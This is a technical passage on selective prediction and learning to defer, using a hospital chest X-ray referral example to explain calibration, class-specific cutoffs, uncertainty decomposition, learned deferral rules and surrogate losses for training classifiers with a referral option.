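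Rabanser and Papernot measured how much such reordering helps, using three image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of all three but barely changed how well confidence ranked the cases. Averaging the probabilities of five separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) improved the ranking most. Temperature scaling can still help when there is a stated cost, because the probabilities must then be accurate enough to compare with a cutoff set outside the model.

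### When one number means two things

Suppose that when a model states a confidence of 0.90, it is correct 90% of the time on X-rays from a hospital's main machine but only 75% of the time on X-rays from a portable one. An error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.15. At this stated confidence, the hospital should act on the model's prediction for X-rays from the main machine, with an expected loss of 0.10, and refer those from the portable machine, with a loss of 0.15 instead of 0.25. If half of the X-rays with this stated confidence come from each machine, the average loss is 0.125.

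A cutoff on stated confidence treats all these X-rays alike. Acting on them gives an average loss of 0.175, and referring them gives 0.15. Recalibration would replace 0.90 with 0.825, the average for the two machines. That number is wrong for every individual X-ray, and the hospital would still refer them all.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of the true probabilities behind one stated probability the *grouping loss*. Whether it does harm depends on the cutoff. If the machines' accuracies at a stated 0.90 were 0.95 and 0.88, both would be above the cutoff, and acting would be right for both. When the accuracies are on opposite sides of the cutoff, adjusting the stated confidence alone cannot remove the harm.

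Wrong probabilities also make a quota refer cases in the wrong order. A portable X-ray with a stated confidence of 0.90 and a true confidence of 0.75 is riskier than one from the main machine with a stated and true confidence of 0.80, but the quota refers the main-machine X-ray first. Each such swap removes 0.20 expected tool errors instead of 0.25.

The hospital can fix this by setting a separate cutoff for each machine, if it records which one took each X-ray. Suppose that on the portable machine the tool is always wrong 2.5 times as often as it reports, so a reported error of 0.10 means an actual error of 0.25. The break-even error of 0.15 then corresponds to a reported error of 0.06, so the cutoff should be 0.85 for the main machine and 0.94 for the portable one.

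Miscalibration is harder to find in groups that nobody has thought to record. One approach is to train a second model to predict the tool's mistakes from the X-ray itself. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a result by Gollakota and colleagues (2025) that links success at this task to *multicalibration*, or calibration within many subgroups at once. If the second model predicts mistakes better than the tool's own confidence does, accuracy must differ between some groups at the same stated confidence. If it doesn't, such groups may still exist, because the second model could be too weak to find them.

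### A separate cutoff for each answer

The hospital can always group X-rays by the label the tool chose. For example, a tool might have been trained where the odds of pneumonia were twice as high as they are at the hospital. If patients with pneumonia look the same in both places, and so do patients without it, the tool's odds of pneumonia are twice the true odds on every X-ray. A stated probability of 0.92 for "positive" then means a true probability of 0.85, and a stated probability of 0.74 for "negative" also means 0.85.

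With $c = 0.15$, the right cutoffs on stated confidence are therefore 0.92 for "positive" and 0.74 for "negative", even though both errors cost the same. Using a single cutoff of 0.85 would mean acting on some positives that should be referred and referring some negatives that should be acted on. The tool ranks cases correctly by probability of pneumonia, but not by confidence. For example, a "positive" with a stated confidence of 0.90 has a true confidence of about 0.82, while a "negative" with a stated confidence of 0.80 has a true confidence of about 0.89.

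Fumera and colleagues proposed class-specific cutoffs in 2000 to deal with errors in the estimated probabilities. They argued against a single cutoff with an example of overlapping classes, in which the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. Raising the cutoff for the first class and lowering it for the second restores the optimal decisions.

One experiment tested separate cutoffs for each class on satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell in England. Two classifiers labelled each pixel as sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots from its brightness in six optical bands and nine radar channels. One compared the pixel with its 21 nearest neighbours in the training set, and the other was a small neural network with 15 hidden units. The training set had 5,124 pixels and the test set had 5,820. A search procedure set the five cutoffs by trying increases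 to each in steps of 0.001, keeping the one that gained the most accuracy per extra referral, and repeating until it reached the referral quota.

For both classifiers, the class-specific cutoffs gave higher accuracy on the remaining pixels than Chow's single cutoff at referral rates up to 20%. However, Fumera and colleagues chose the cutoffs on the test pixels, which favours the class-specific cutoffs. Chow's rule is the special case in which all five cutoffs are equal, so the best five can never do worse than the best single cutoff on the data used to choose them. Some of the advantage may therefore come from fitting chance patterns in the test pixels. A fairer test would have chosen the cutoffs on one set of pixels and measured accuracy on another.

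Class-specific cutoffs also don't solve the problem of the two X-ray machines. If the tool answers "positive" with confidence 0.90 for images from both, we can't tell from the answer which machine took the image.

### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the model

An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over the weights, which gives more probability to settings that fit the training data and the developers' prior assumptions. To predict, it draws many settings, each of which is a complete model, and averages their probabilities to get the *predictive probability*. Researchers cannot compute this average exactly for large networks, so they approximate it, often with a deep ensemble.

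Predictions from the sampled models can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more training data won't reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and it shrinks with more training data.

Suppose that on X-ray C, every sampled model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.6, while on X-ray D, 60% of the sampled models give it a probability of 1 and 40% give it 0. The average is 0.6 on both, so the tool answers "positive" on both. If the distribution over models is right, each answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, because that chance is the average of the models' probabilities for "positive".

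Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, give the formulas for splitting this uncertainty when every mistake costs 1. Write $p_\theta(k)$ for the probability that sampled model $\theta$ gives to label $k$, and $\bar p(k)$ for the average over models. Then

$$T = 1 - \max_k \bar p(k), \qquad E = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_k p_\theta(k)\big] - \max_k \bar p(k), \qquad A = T - E.$$

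$T$ is the total chance of error, $E$ is the part due to uncertainty about the model, and $A$ is the part due to noise.

| | X-ray C | X-ray D |
|---|---|---|
| Total, $T$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Noise, $A$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model uncertainty, $E$ | 0 | 0.4 |

If the referral cost $c$ is constant, the best rule refers when $T > c$. The hospital should refer both X-rays if $c$ is below 0.4 and neither if it is above. A hospital that thresholded model uncertainty instead, because it considered that kind more serious, would keep C when $c = 0.15$, and its expected loss would be 0.25 higher than if it had referred C.

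The split matters when the person reviewing the case faces the same noise as the model. A specialist who knew the true probability of pneumonia for any X-ray, but nothing else about the patient, would be right 60% of the time on C, the same as the tool. On D, the specialist would know which group of models is correct and would always be right. With a review fee of 0.05 and equal numbers of C and D, referring both gives an average loss of 0.25, while referring only D gives 0.225.

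Franc and Paplham derive this rule by replacing the tool's loss in the objective with its *regret*, which is the tool's loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor, one that knows the true probabilities. Each rejection has a fixed cost $\delta$, and the best rule rejects when $E > \delta$. In the example, the specialist is that predictor and $\delta$ is the review fee.

Real radiologists usually fall somewhere in between. They may know the patient's history, which removes some of the noise but not all of it. If a share $\rho$ of the noise remains for the person, and the person makes no other mistakes, the expected loss from a referral is $f + \rho A$. Referral is then better when

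$$(1 - \rho)\,A + E > f.$$

At $\rho = 0$ the person is always right, so the referral decision depends only on total uncertainty, while at $\rho = 1$ it depends only on model uncertainty. At $\rho = 0.5$ referral raises accuracy by 0.2 on C and 0.4 on D, so the hospital should refer both at a fee of 0.05 but only D at 0.3.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive the same family of rules by limiting both the average loss and the average regret on the cases that the tool decides. Under these limits, the rule with the highest coverage puts a cutoff on $(1 - \lambda)A + \lambda E$, for some $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 1/(2 - \rho)$ gives the same ranking as the formula above.

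### Can current methods tell the two apart?

Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated data. They drew a random cubic curve, added noise of known size, and trained on samples of various sizes, averaging the results over 3,000 trials. Referring by model uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every sample size. With small samples, referring by total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the total was model uncertainty. With more data, noise made up most of the total and the two rules diverged. The simulation favoured the method because the true curves came from the same distribution that the method assumed, so its estimate of model uncertainty was exact.

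Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which many people had labelled each image, and approximated each label's probability by the share of people who chose it. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Eight others, from the DCIC collection, cover subjects such as plankton, microscopy and tree species, and a tenth contains people's guesses at the ages of faces. The researchers ranked 14 uncertainty methods twice, once by how well each method's estimate of model uncertainty identified images with high total loss, and once by how well it identified images with high regret.

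The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H, 0.92 on the age data and a median of 0.81 on the DCIC sets, where 1 means identical rankings. Most of these figures use the log loss, which penalises inaccurate probabilities as well as wrong labels. The rankings were probably similar because most images with high regret also had high total loss, so a score that identified one kind also identified the other. On data like these, a hospital would lose little by ignoring the split.

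The two rankings diverged when noise and regret were high on different images, and on one set of tree photographs their correlation dropped to 0.25. Training on everyone's labels instead of one label per image brought the models closer to the human answers and reduced regret. Regret's median share of total loss on the DCIC sets fell from 0.59 to 0.37.

Separate estimates of $A$ and $E$ hardly helped in these situations, where they should help most. On that tree set and another called Pig, the researchers looked for the best weighted sum of each method's two estimates and measured its distance from the best possible rule, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. For the typical method, the distance was 0.28 on the trees and 0.40 on Pig, only 9% and 4% smaller than with the better of the two estimates alone. They chose the weights on the test images, which should have made the methods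 look better than they are. A hospital that wants to refer X-ray D but not X-ray C would be relying on a distinction that current methods make poorly.

### Changed data

A cutoff corrected on last year's cases can fail on this year's if the mix of cases changes, even if the tool behaves the same way on each kind of case. When a fifth of the X-rays with a stated confidence of 0.90 come from the portable machine, the tool is right on 87% of them, and a hospital that can't tell which machine took each X-ray should accept the tool's answers. If the portable machine's share rises above a third, accuracy falls below 85% and the hospital should refer these X-rays instead. At a share of one half, keeping the old cutoff adds 0.025 to the expected loss on each one.

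Larger changes can damage the ranking as well. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on photographs artificially corrupted to varying degrees, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital outside its training data. At each level of coverage, they compared accuracy with that of an ideal selector, which keeps every correct answer before any wrong one. The gap widened as the change grew more severe, and they concluded that the classifiers had become confidently wrong.

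That conclusion needs some care, because no real score can identify every right answer, as the ideal selector does. The tool whose probability of error is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 is right on 75% of all X-rays and, with a perfect ranking, on 90% of the 40% it decides. The ideal selector would reach 100%, so there is a gap of 10 points even with no ranking error. Corrupting an image removes information about what it shows, so part of the wider gap may come from extra noise, which would remain even with a perfect ranking.

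Doku's film ratings are a clearer case of a confidence score that stops working. Doku used a model trained on early ratings to predict later ones, then dropped the least confident predictions. When he measured confidence by the number of past ratings, dropping 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 stars to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than dropping none. The number of past ratings shows how much data the model had, but not whether a viewer's taste had since changed. Missing data was the main problem for new viewers, and for them, measuring confidence by each film's number of ratings reduced the error from 1.057 to 1.012.

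Disagreement among five models trained from different random starts was a better guide to the later ratings. Dropping the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one slight rise along the way. Doku also trained a classifier to spot predictions with unusually large errors, defined as the worst 5% in the training data. The classifier ranked a large error above an ordinary one 71% of the time on the training ratings and 62% of the time on the later ones; guessing would achieve 50%. The share of errors that counted as large rose from 5% on the training ratings to 14% on the later ones. Doku attributes this to changes over time, but some of the rise would probably have occurred without any change in taste, because a model usually makes smaller errors on the ratings it was fitted to.

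Referring every unfamiliar input, such as an image from a new scanner, can still miss the tool's errors. Paplhám and colleagues also tested their 14 methods on detecting unfamiliar images, which they mixed in from other datasets. On CIFAR-10H, a method's rank on this task had almost no relation to its rank at finding regret, with correlations of 0.18 when the unfamiliar images looked similar to the originals and 0.04 when they looked very different. The best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs compares how common an image is in the old and new data, regardless of whether the tool gets it right, so it would flag a clear X-ray from a new scanner that the tool reads correctly and pass a familiar-looking one that the tool gets wrong.

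## Learning the referral rule from data

Under a referral budget, the hospital should refer the X-rays with the largest loss difference, which is the tool's expected loss minus the radiologist's. But when an X-ray arrives, the hospital doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia, and it can learn the radiologist's answer only by referring the case. So it has to predict the loss difference from the X-ray and the tool's output. *Learned deferral* fits a model to past cases to make this prediction.

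For each past case, the hospital needs the tool's answer, a radiologist's answer and the correct diagnosis. If the same radiologist supplied both the answer and the diagnosis, that radiologist would never appear to make a mistake. In the chest X-ray example in *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023), the diagnosis could come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the human answer from another radiologist who took no part in the consensus. Each training case then needs at least four readings, so the hospital may have few such cases.

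### Predicting the gain for a fixed model

Jitkrittum and colleagues leave the first model as it is and train a small extra model to predict the gain from referral. They work with cascades, so a larger model stands in for the person. They compare three versions, which differ in what the extra model learns to predict:

| Version | Target for each past case | Refer when |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, 0 otherwise | prediction is above the fee |
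| Diff-Prob | the second model's probability for the correct label minus the first model's | prediction is above the fee |
| MaxProb | the second model's confidence | prediction minus the first model's confidence is above the fee |

Diff-01 estimates the right quantity, the gain in accuracy from referral. If the radiologist is right on 95 of 100 atypical X-rays and the tool on 70, the training targets add up to $95 - 70 = 25$, regardless of how their errors overlap. The average target is therefore 0.25, which equals the gain. A model trained to minimise squared error learns this average.

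The other two versions use the second model's probabilities. MaxProb doesn't need the correct labels, but it inherits any overconfidence in either model. Radiologists seldom attach a probability to each reading, so Diff-01 is the easiest of the three to use with people.

The drawback of Diff-01 is that each target contains little information. On ordinary X-rays the radiologist is right 90% of the time and the tool 85%. If their errors are independent, the target is 1 on 13.5% of these X-rays, −1 on 8.5% and 0 on the rest. The average target over 100 of these X-rays has a standard error of about 0.047, almost as large as the 0.05 gain it estimates. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,200.

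Jitkrittum and colleagues bound the loss that such errors can cause. With high probability, the learned Diff-01 rule has an expected loss above that of the best rule by at most

$$2\sqrt{\text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}}.$$

The *approximation error* is the mean squared difference between the true gain and the best prediction the chosen type of extra model could make. The *estimation error* comes from having limited data. It grows with the variety of functions the extra model can represent and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of past cases.

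The bound has this form because a wrong decision increases the expected loss by the distance between the true gain and the fee. When the decision is wrong, the fee lies between the true gain and the predicted one, so this increase can't exceed the error in the prediction. The average error is at most the square root of the mean squared error. This argument gives the bound without the factor of 2. If the approximation error is zero, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of cases, so halving it takes 16 times as many cases.

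The approximation error also includes the effect of any information the extra model doesn't receive. In the experiments of Jitkrittum and colleagues, the extra model received only the first model's probabilities for all the labels. With two labels, those reduce to a single number, so the learned rule can only choose which ranges of that number to refer. With 100 or more labels, the probabilities also indicate roughly what kind of image the first model was given.

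### Where the learned rules helped

The first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose categories include 119 kinds of dog. The first model, MobileNet V2, was a small network trained on every category. The second, EfficientNet B0, was a larger network trained on all the dog images but only a fraction of the others. Reducing that fraction made the second model more specialized in dogs.

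To see how much a better rule could gain, Jitkrittum and colleagues first ran both models on every image and compared their confidence, which a working cascade wouldn't do because it saves no computation. This comparison barely improved on a confidence cutoff when the second model had trained on the full training set. The gain was large when the second model had seen only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images, because the cutoff sent it many photographs that it couldn't classify.

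The learned rules, which decide without running the second model, also achieved gains, especially when they referred few images. They referred mostly images of dogs. When the second model was trained on everything, the confidence cutoff was again highly competitive.

Two further experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. In one, the training images of 10 or 25 categories received random labels, so both models did poorly on those categories. A confidence cutoff referred images from those categories first, which did not improve accuracy. The learned rules left the images on which the first model had extremely low confidence with that model, and were more accurate than the cutoff over a wide range of referral rates.

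In the other experiment, only 50 or 25 of the categories had the usual 500 training images, and the rest had 50 each. The test images were spread evenly over all the categories. The 56-layer network did better on the rare categories than the 8-layer one. Diff-01 learned to refer images from the rare categories to it and showed the clearest gains. When the data was not corrupted, the learned rules gained little or nothing.

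Learned rules therefore need a second decision-maker whose accuracy varies predictably with the available inputs. If nothing predicts the second model's confidence, the best prediction is its average. MaxProb then subtracts the first model's confidence from a constant, which amounts to a confidence cutoff. Diff-01 does not default to a cutoff in this case, because it has to learn both models' accuracy from the data.

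A learned referral rule can also fit chance patterns. When the second model had trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its mistakes were harder to predict. Diff-01 did well on the images used to fit it but lost that advantage on the test images, even though the extra model had only two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

### Density-ratio losses

In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (May 2026), Soen, Thobaben and colleagues also keep the first model fixed but train the rule differently. They create two reweighted copies of the past cases. In one, a case counts for more when the tool did well on it, and in the other, when the expert did well. A small network then learns to tell the two copies apart. If an X-ray looks as if it came from the expert's copy, the system refers it.

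The weight of a case is $e^{-\text{loss}/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a *temperature* that the developer chooses. If a mistake has loss 1, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong answer has weight $\varepsilon = e^{-1/\gamma}$, which is 0.135 at $\gamma = 0.5$. Let $\varepsilon_e$ be the same quantity for the expert, who may have a different temperature. The network in effect estimates the *density ratio*

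$$\rho(x) = \frac{m(x) + \varepsilon\,(1 - m(x))}{a(x) + \varepsilon_e\,(1 - a(x))}$$

The ratio is computed up to a constant factor, and the system refers the cases in which it is low. With both temperatures set to 0.5, the first section's X-ray A has a ratio of $0.931/0.914 = 1.02$ and X-ray B has a ratio of $0.741/0.914 = 0.81$. With any cutoff between these values, the system refers only B.

If the two temperatures are equal, the ratio may rank cases differently from the gain $a(x) - m(x)$. But Soen and colleagues prove that when every mistake costs the same, the right pair of temperatures makes the rule exact at any given fee $f$. Rearranging the ratio shows which pairs work:

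$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon_e}{1 - \varepsilon_e} = f.$$

With no fee, the tool's temperature should equal the expert's, but with a fee of 0.05 and an expert temperature of 0.5, it should be about 0.57. A hospital that wants the exact guarantee must therefore retrain the rule whenever its fee changes.

As both temperatures approach zero, the density-ratio rule becomes similar to Diff-01. With a squared loss for the network, it then compares $(a - m)/(a + m)$ with its cutoff, while Diff-01 compares $a - m$. Suppose referral raises accuracy from $m = 0.50$ to $a = 0.60$ on one X-ray and from $m = 0.85$ to $a = 0.95$ on another. The gains are equal, but the ratios are 0.091 and 0.056, so the density-ratio rule refers the harder X-ray first.

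The main experiments used a temperature of 0.5 for both models, smoother losses in place of the count of mistakes, and one trained network for every referral rate. The exact guarantee covers none of these choices, so the results are the only evidence for this setup. The data were CIFAR-100 and MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, both clean and with the kinds of corruption Jitkrittum and colleagues used. A larger network again served as the expert.

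On clean data, all the methods performed about equally well, including a plain confidence cutoff. On corrupted data, the density-ratio losses ranked first or second and consistently beat the cutoff. The cutoff did extremely badly on a set of skin images when the second model was a specialist.

Diff-01 was the strongest competing method. It beat the density-ratio losses on CIFAR-100 with rare categories and on the skin images with a specialist, though its results on the skin images varied more between runs. It did very badly on the tissue images with a specialist, and Soen and colleagues think overfitting may be the cause. One of the two versions of their own method also lost accuracy on those images.

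These comparisons give the learned rules an advantage, because Soen and colleagues fitted them on clean images like those in the test, while the confidence cutoff relied on a model trained on corrupted ones. A hospital with clean recent cases could also use those cases to recalibrate the tool or set a separate cutoff for each answer, and that alone might produce some of the gain.

### Training the model for the cases it will keep

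So far the tool hasn't changed. Developers usually train a model to do as well as possible on every case, but a tool that refers some X-rays doesn't need to do well on the ones it refers. Okati and colleagues show that the model that performs best when it decides every case is generally not the best one to use with a referral rule.

Suppose a tool must give every patient the same severity score. Half the patients have a true severity of 2 and half have 6, and the loss is the squared error. The radiologist's expected loss is 5 on the first group and 1 on the second. The best single score is 4, with a loss of 4 on each patient. With that score, the hospital should refer only the second group, which gives an average loss of $(4 + 1)/2 = 2.5$. But once those patients go to the radiologist, the hospital can change the tool's score to 2, and the average loss falls to $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$.

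The general argument uses the *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the model's parameters change. In a model trained on every case, the gradient averages to zero over all the cases, because otherwise a small change to the parameters would lower the loss. In the example, the gradient is $2 \times (4 - 2) = 4$ on the first group and $2 \times (4 - 6) = -4$ on the second. If the gradients on the referred cases don't average to zero, neither do those on the remaining cases, so a small change to the parameters lowers the loss on the cases the model keeps.

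The argument doesn't apply to a model flexible enough to give the true posterior probability on every input. Such a model already predicts as well as possible on every input, so referring some cases doesn't improve its predictions on the others. Retraining matters when the model is too simple for the task or was trained on too little data.

The difficulty is that the best rule depends on the model and the best model depends on the rule. Okati and colleagues alternate between the two:

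1. Train the model on all past cases.
2. For each past case, subtract the person's loss from the model's. Keep the share $1 - b$ with the lowest differences, where $b$ is the referral budget. If the model has the lower loss on more cases than that, keep all of those.
3. Continue training the model on the kept cases only, then return to step 2.
4. After the last round, train a separate model to predict from the input alone which cases the rule refers.

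Step 4 is necessary because step 2 uses the correct label and the person's answer, which the hospital has only for past cases.

With small enough training steps, every round lowers the average loss, though the procedure may settle on a solution that only small changes can't improve. If the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), Okati and colleagues prove that the final loss exceeds the best possible by at most

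$$\frac{4H^2\,\Lambda_{\max}}{\Lambda_{\min}^2\,(1-b)^2}.$$

Here $H$ bounds how fast the loss can change with the parameters, and $\Lambda_{\min}$ and $\Lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. They call this a global convergence guarantee, but the limit need not be small. At a budget of 80%, it is 25 times its value with no referrals.

Step 2 also has a weakness when labels are noisy. Among patients with X-rays like B, 30% have pneumonia and the tool answers "negative". In training, the tool's loss is higher on the patients who turn out to be ill, so the procedure tends to refer them and keep the healthy ones. The tool then trains on a group with too few pneumonias, and its stated probability of pneumonia can fall well below 0.30. Nobody can tell from a new X-ray like B whether the patient is ill or healthy.

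### Tests of the alternating method

Okati and colleagues first tested the method on 72 simulated points. The target followed a shallow S-shaped curve over half of the input range and a steep one over the other half, but the model could fit only one S-shaped curve. The simulated people's random errors were larger on the shallow half. There was no limit on referrals.

| Model | Referral rule | Average loss |
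|---|---|---|
| Trained on every case | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained on every case | The best for this model | 0.0020 |
| Trained together with the rule | The best for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained together with the rule | The best for the model trained on every case | 0.0031 |

Judging by the size of the simulated errors, people alone would have had an average loss of about 0.0038. Adding referral to the original model therefore gave a lower loss than either the model or the people alone. Training the model and the referral rule together cut the remaining loss by more than half. The model learned to predict very accurately in some parts of the range, and cases in the other parts were referred to people.

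The last row shows the danger of changing only one part of such a system. With the old rule, the retrained model did worse than the original model had, because the rule gave it cases it no longer handled well. A hospital that updates its tool after joint training has to update the referral rule at the same time.

The tests on real data used 24,783 tweets and 10,000 images of galaxies. Three to five people had labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither, and more than 30 had labelled each galaxy as one of two types. The researchers treated the most common label as correct. When the system referred a test case, they picked one of the labels people had given it at random to serve as the human answer.

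The alternating method did better than both of the confidence-based rules described earlier with the budget theorem. The comparison also included a surrogate loss from Mozannar and Sontag and a learned rule paired with a model trained on every case. Across all methods and budgets, the alternating method reached the lowest test error on both datasets, at a budget of 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies.

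The setup probably overstates human accuracy, because the labellers helped set the correct answers. When a tweet's three labellers agreed, the simulated human could never be wrong. This matters most for the tweets, which had few labels each, and may partly explain why the best budget for them was so high.

### One loss for both decisions

The alternating method trains the model and the rule in turn, while another approach trains them together with a single loss. For this loss, developers use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth stand-in for the number of mistakes the combined system makes. The number of mistakes is harder to minimise because it changes in jumps as the parameters change, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction.

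Mozannar and Sontag treat "refer" as one more label. The network gives a probability $q_k$ to each of the $K$ ordinary labels and a probability $q_{\text{ref}}$ to "refer", and these add up to 1. On a past case with correct label $y$, the loss is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[\text{person right}]\,\log q_{\text{ref}},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the person's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The first term rewards the network for a high probability on the correct label. The second rewards it for a high probability on "refer", but only in cases that the person got right.

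Averaged over all cases with input $x$, the loss is

$$-\sum_k \eta_k(x)\,\log q_k - a(x)\,\log q_{\text{ref}}.$$

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to $1 + a(x)$. A sum of this kind is smallest when each probability is proportional to its weight, so

$$q_k = \frac{\eta_k(x)}{1 + a(x)}, \qquad q_{\text{ref}} = \frac{a(x)}{1 + a(x)}.$$

"Refer" therefore has the highest probability exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the most likely label, which is the optimal rule when there is no fee. If the radiologist is right 90% of the time, the network's probabilities for X-ray A would be 0.484 for "positive", 0.042 for "negative" and 0.474 for "refer", so the tool answers. For X-ray B, the probabilities would be 0.158, 0.368 and 0.474, so the tool refers. A more general version of the loss can include a review fee by weighting each action by how much less it costs than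 the most expensive one.

A surrogate loss is *Bayes-consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions gives the optimal rule. This one is, but an adjustment that Mozannar and Sontag suggest can make it inconsistent. They multiply the first term by a factor $\alpha$ when the person is right, so that training focuses on the cases the person got wrong. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a radiologist who is right 90% of the time on ill and healthy patients alike, the weight on "positive" for X-ray A falls from 0.92 to 0.506. The weight on "refer" is still 0.90, so the network would wrongly refer A even with unlimited data.

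Bayes consistency alone is a weak reason to choose joint training. Training one model to diagnose and another to predict the person's mistakes, as Raghu and colleagues did, leads to the same optimal rule if both models are flexible enough and have enough data. The case for joint training depends on the models being too inflexible, or having too little data, to reach that rule.

### Why joint training is hard

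Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which training the classifier separately from the referral rule fails. The patients form two groups, and the expert reads the larger group perfectly. The classifier must separate positives from negatives with a straight line, and the referral rule must also be a straight line. A classifier trained on all the patients separates positives from negatives poorly in both groups. It should be trained only on the smaller group, because the referral rule can send the larger group to the expert.

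Their own loss doesn't reliably find such solutions. Mozannar and colleagues constructed data on which one line for the classifier and another for the referral rule together make no mistakes. They trained systems on it with several earlier methods, including the surrogate loss above and the alternating method, and none found a good pair of lines. Bayes consistency doesn't rule out this failure, because it concerns the best of all functions, which a network restricted to straight lines can't represent.

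The problem is hard for any method. Without referral, a computer can quickly find a line that separates two classes perfectly, if there is one. With referral, Mozannar and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a pair of lines with an error rate even slightly below one half, although a perfect pair exists. (The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problems, are different, as most computer scientists believe.)

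In the proof, the person always answers "negative". The combined system then answers "positive" only if the case is on the side of the referral line where cases are not referred and on the positive side of the classifier's line. Finding a good pair of lines therefore means learning, from examples, a region bounded by two lines, which earlier work had shown is hard in general when the inputs have many dimensions. A hospital's data may be much easier to learn from than the worst case, but no method is guaranteed to work in general.

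Mozannar and colleagues find the exact best pair on the training cases with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each case has two such variables, one for whether the classifier is wrong and one for whether the system refers. The program can include a referral budget or require equal error rates across groups of patients, but it handles only problems of moderate size. For larger ones, they designed another surrogate loss, which does recover a perfect pair if one exists and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

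Later work has tried to obtain both kinds of guarantee at once. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that surrogate losses for choosing among several experts share the older losses' failure on problems that a classifier and referral rule could together solve without error. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves bounds for several experts that hold within a limited class of models, not only over all functions. These bounds limit how far the true loss can be above its best value, given how far the surrogate loss is above its own best value.

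### When the rule needs more data than the models

Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, train several classifiers, each with a known cost, together with the rule that chooses among them. This setting suits a set of models better than it suits a hospital, which can't retrain its radiologists along with the tool.

They prove that their surrogate losses are Bayes-consistent and bound the excess true loss. With $T$ classifiers and $K$ labels, if the rule picks a classifier straight away, the excess true loss is at most $T(K-1)$ times the excess surrogate loss. If the system runs the classifiers in order and decides after each whether to stop, the factor is $2^{T-1}(K-1)$. For five classifiers and two labels, the factors are 5 and 16. They also show that the second factor can't be lowered in general. The worst cases occur when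 every decision to stop or continue is a near-tie.

In their simulations the classifiers learned quickly, but the rule needed many more labelled cases. This fits the earlier arithmetic for Diff-01, where measuring a small gain took thousands of cases. Liu and colleagues therefore use unlabelled cases to correct the rule after training. The most accurate classifier predicts the missing labels, and a smaller labelled sample shows how far off its predictions are. They use both to calculate a confidence interval for how much loss a different choice of classifier would save. They change the rule's choice only if the whole interval is at or above zero.

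In a simulation with 1,000 labelled cases for training, another 1,000 for the correction and 20,000 unlabelled cases, they report that the correction repaired 10.65% of routing errors and introduced 1.45%. A hospital could use the same idea, but it would need the radiologist's answer on each unlabelled X-ray, which takes reading time.

Liu and colleagues also tested the joint losses with language models. They trained lightweight classifiers on the answers that three Llama 3 models, with 1, 70 and 405 billion parameters, gave to school mathematics and common-sense questions. The rule identified some mathematics questions that the smallest model answered more accurately than usual. As they raised the cost of the larger models, the rule sent more questions to the smallest one, and its accuracy on the questions it received fell. The joint losses gave a lower total of errors and costs than several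 other methods that trained the parts separately or together. But full joint training can take a lot of computation, and Liu and colleagues note that their loss can be harder to minimise than the common logarithmic loss.
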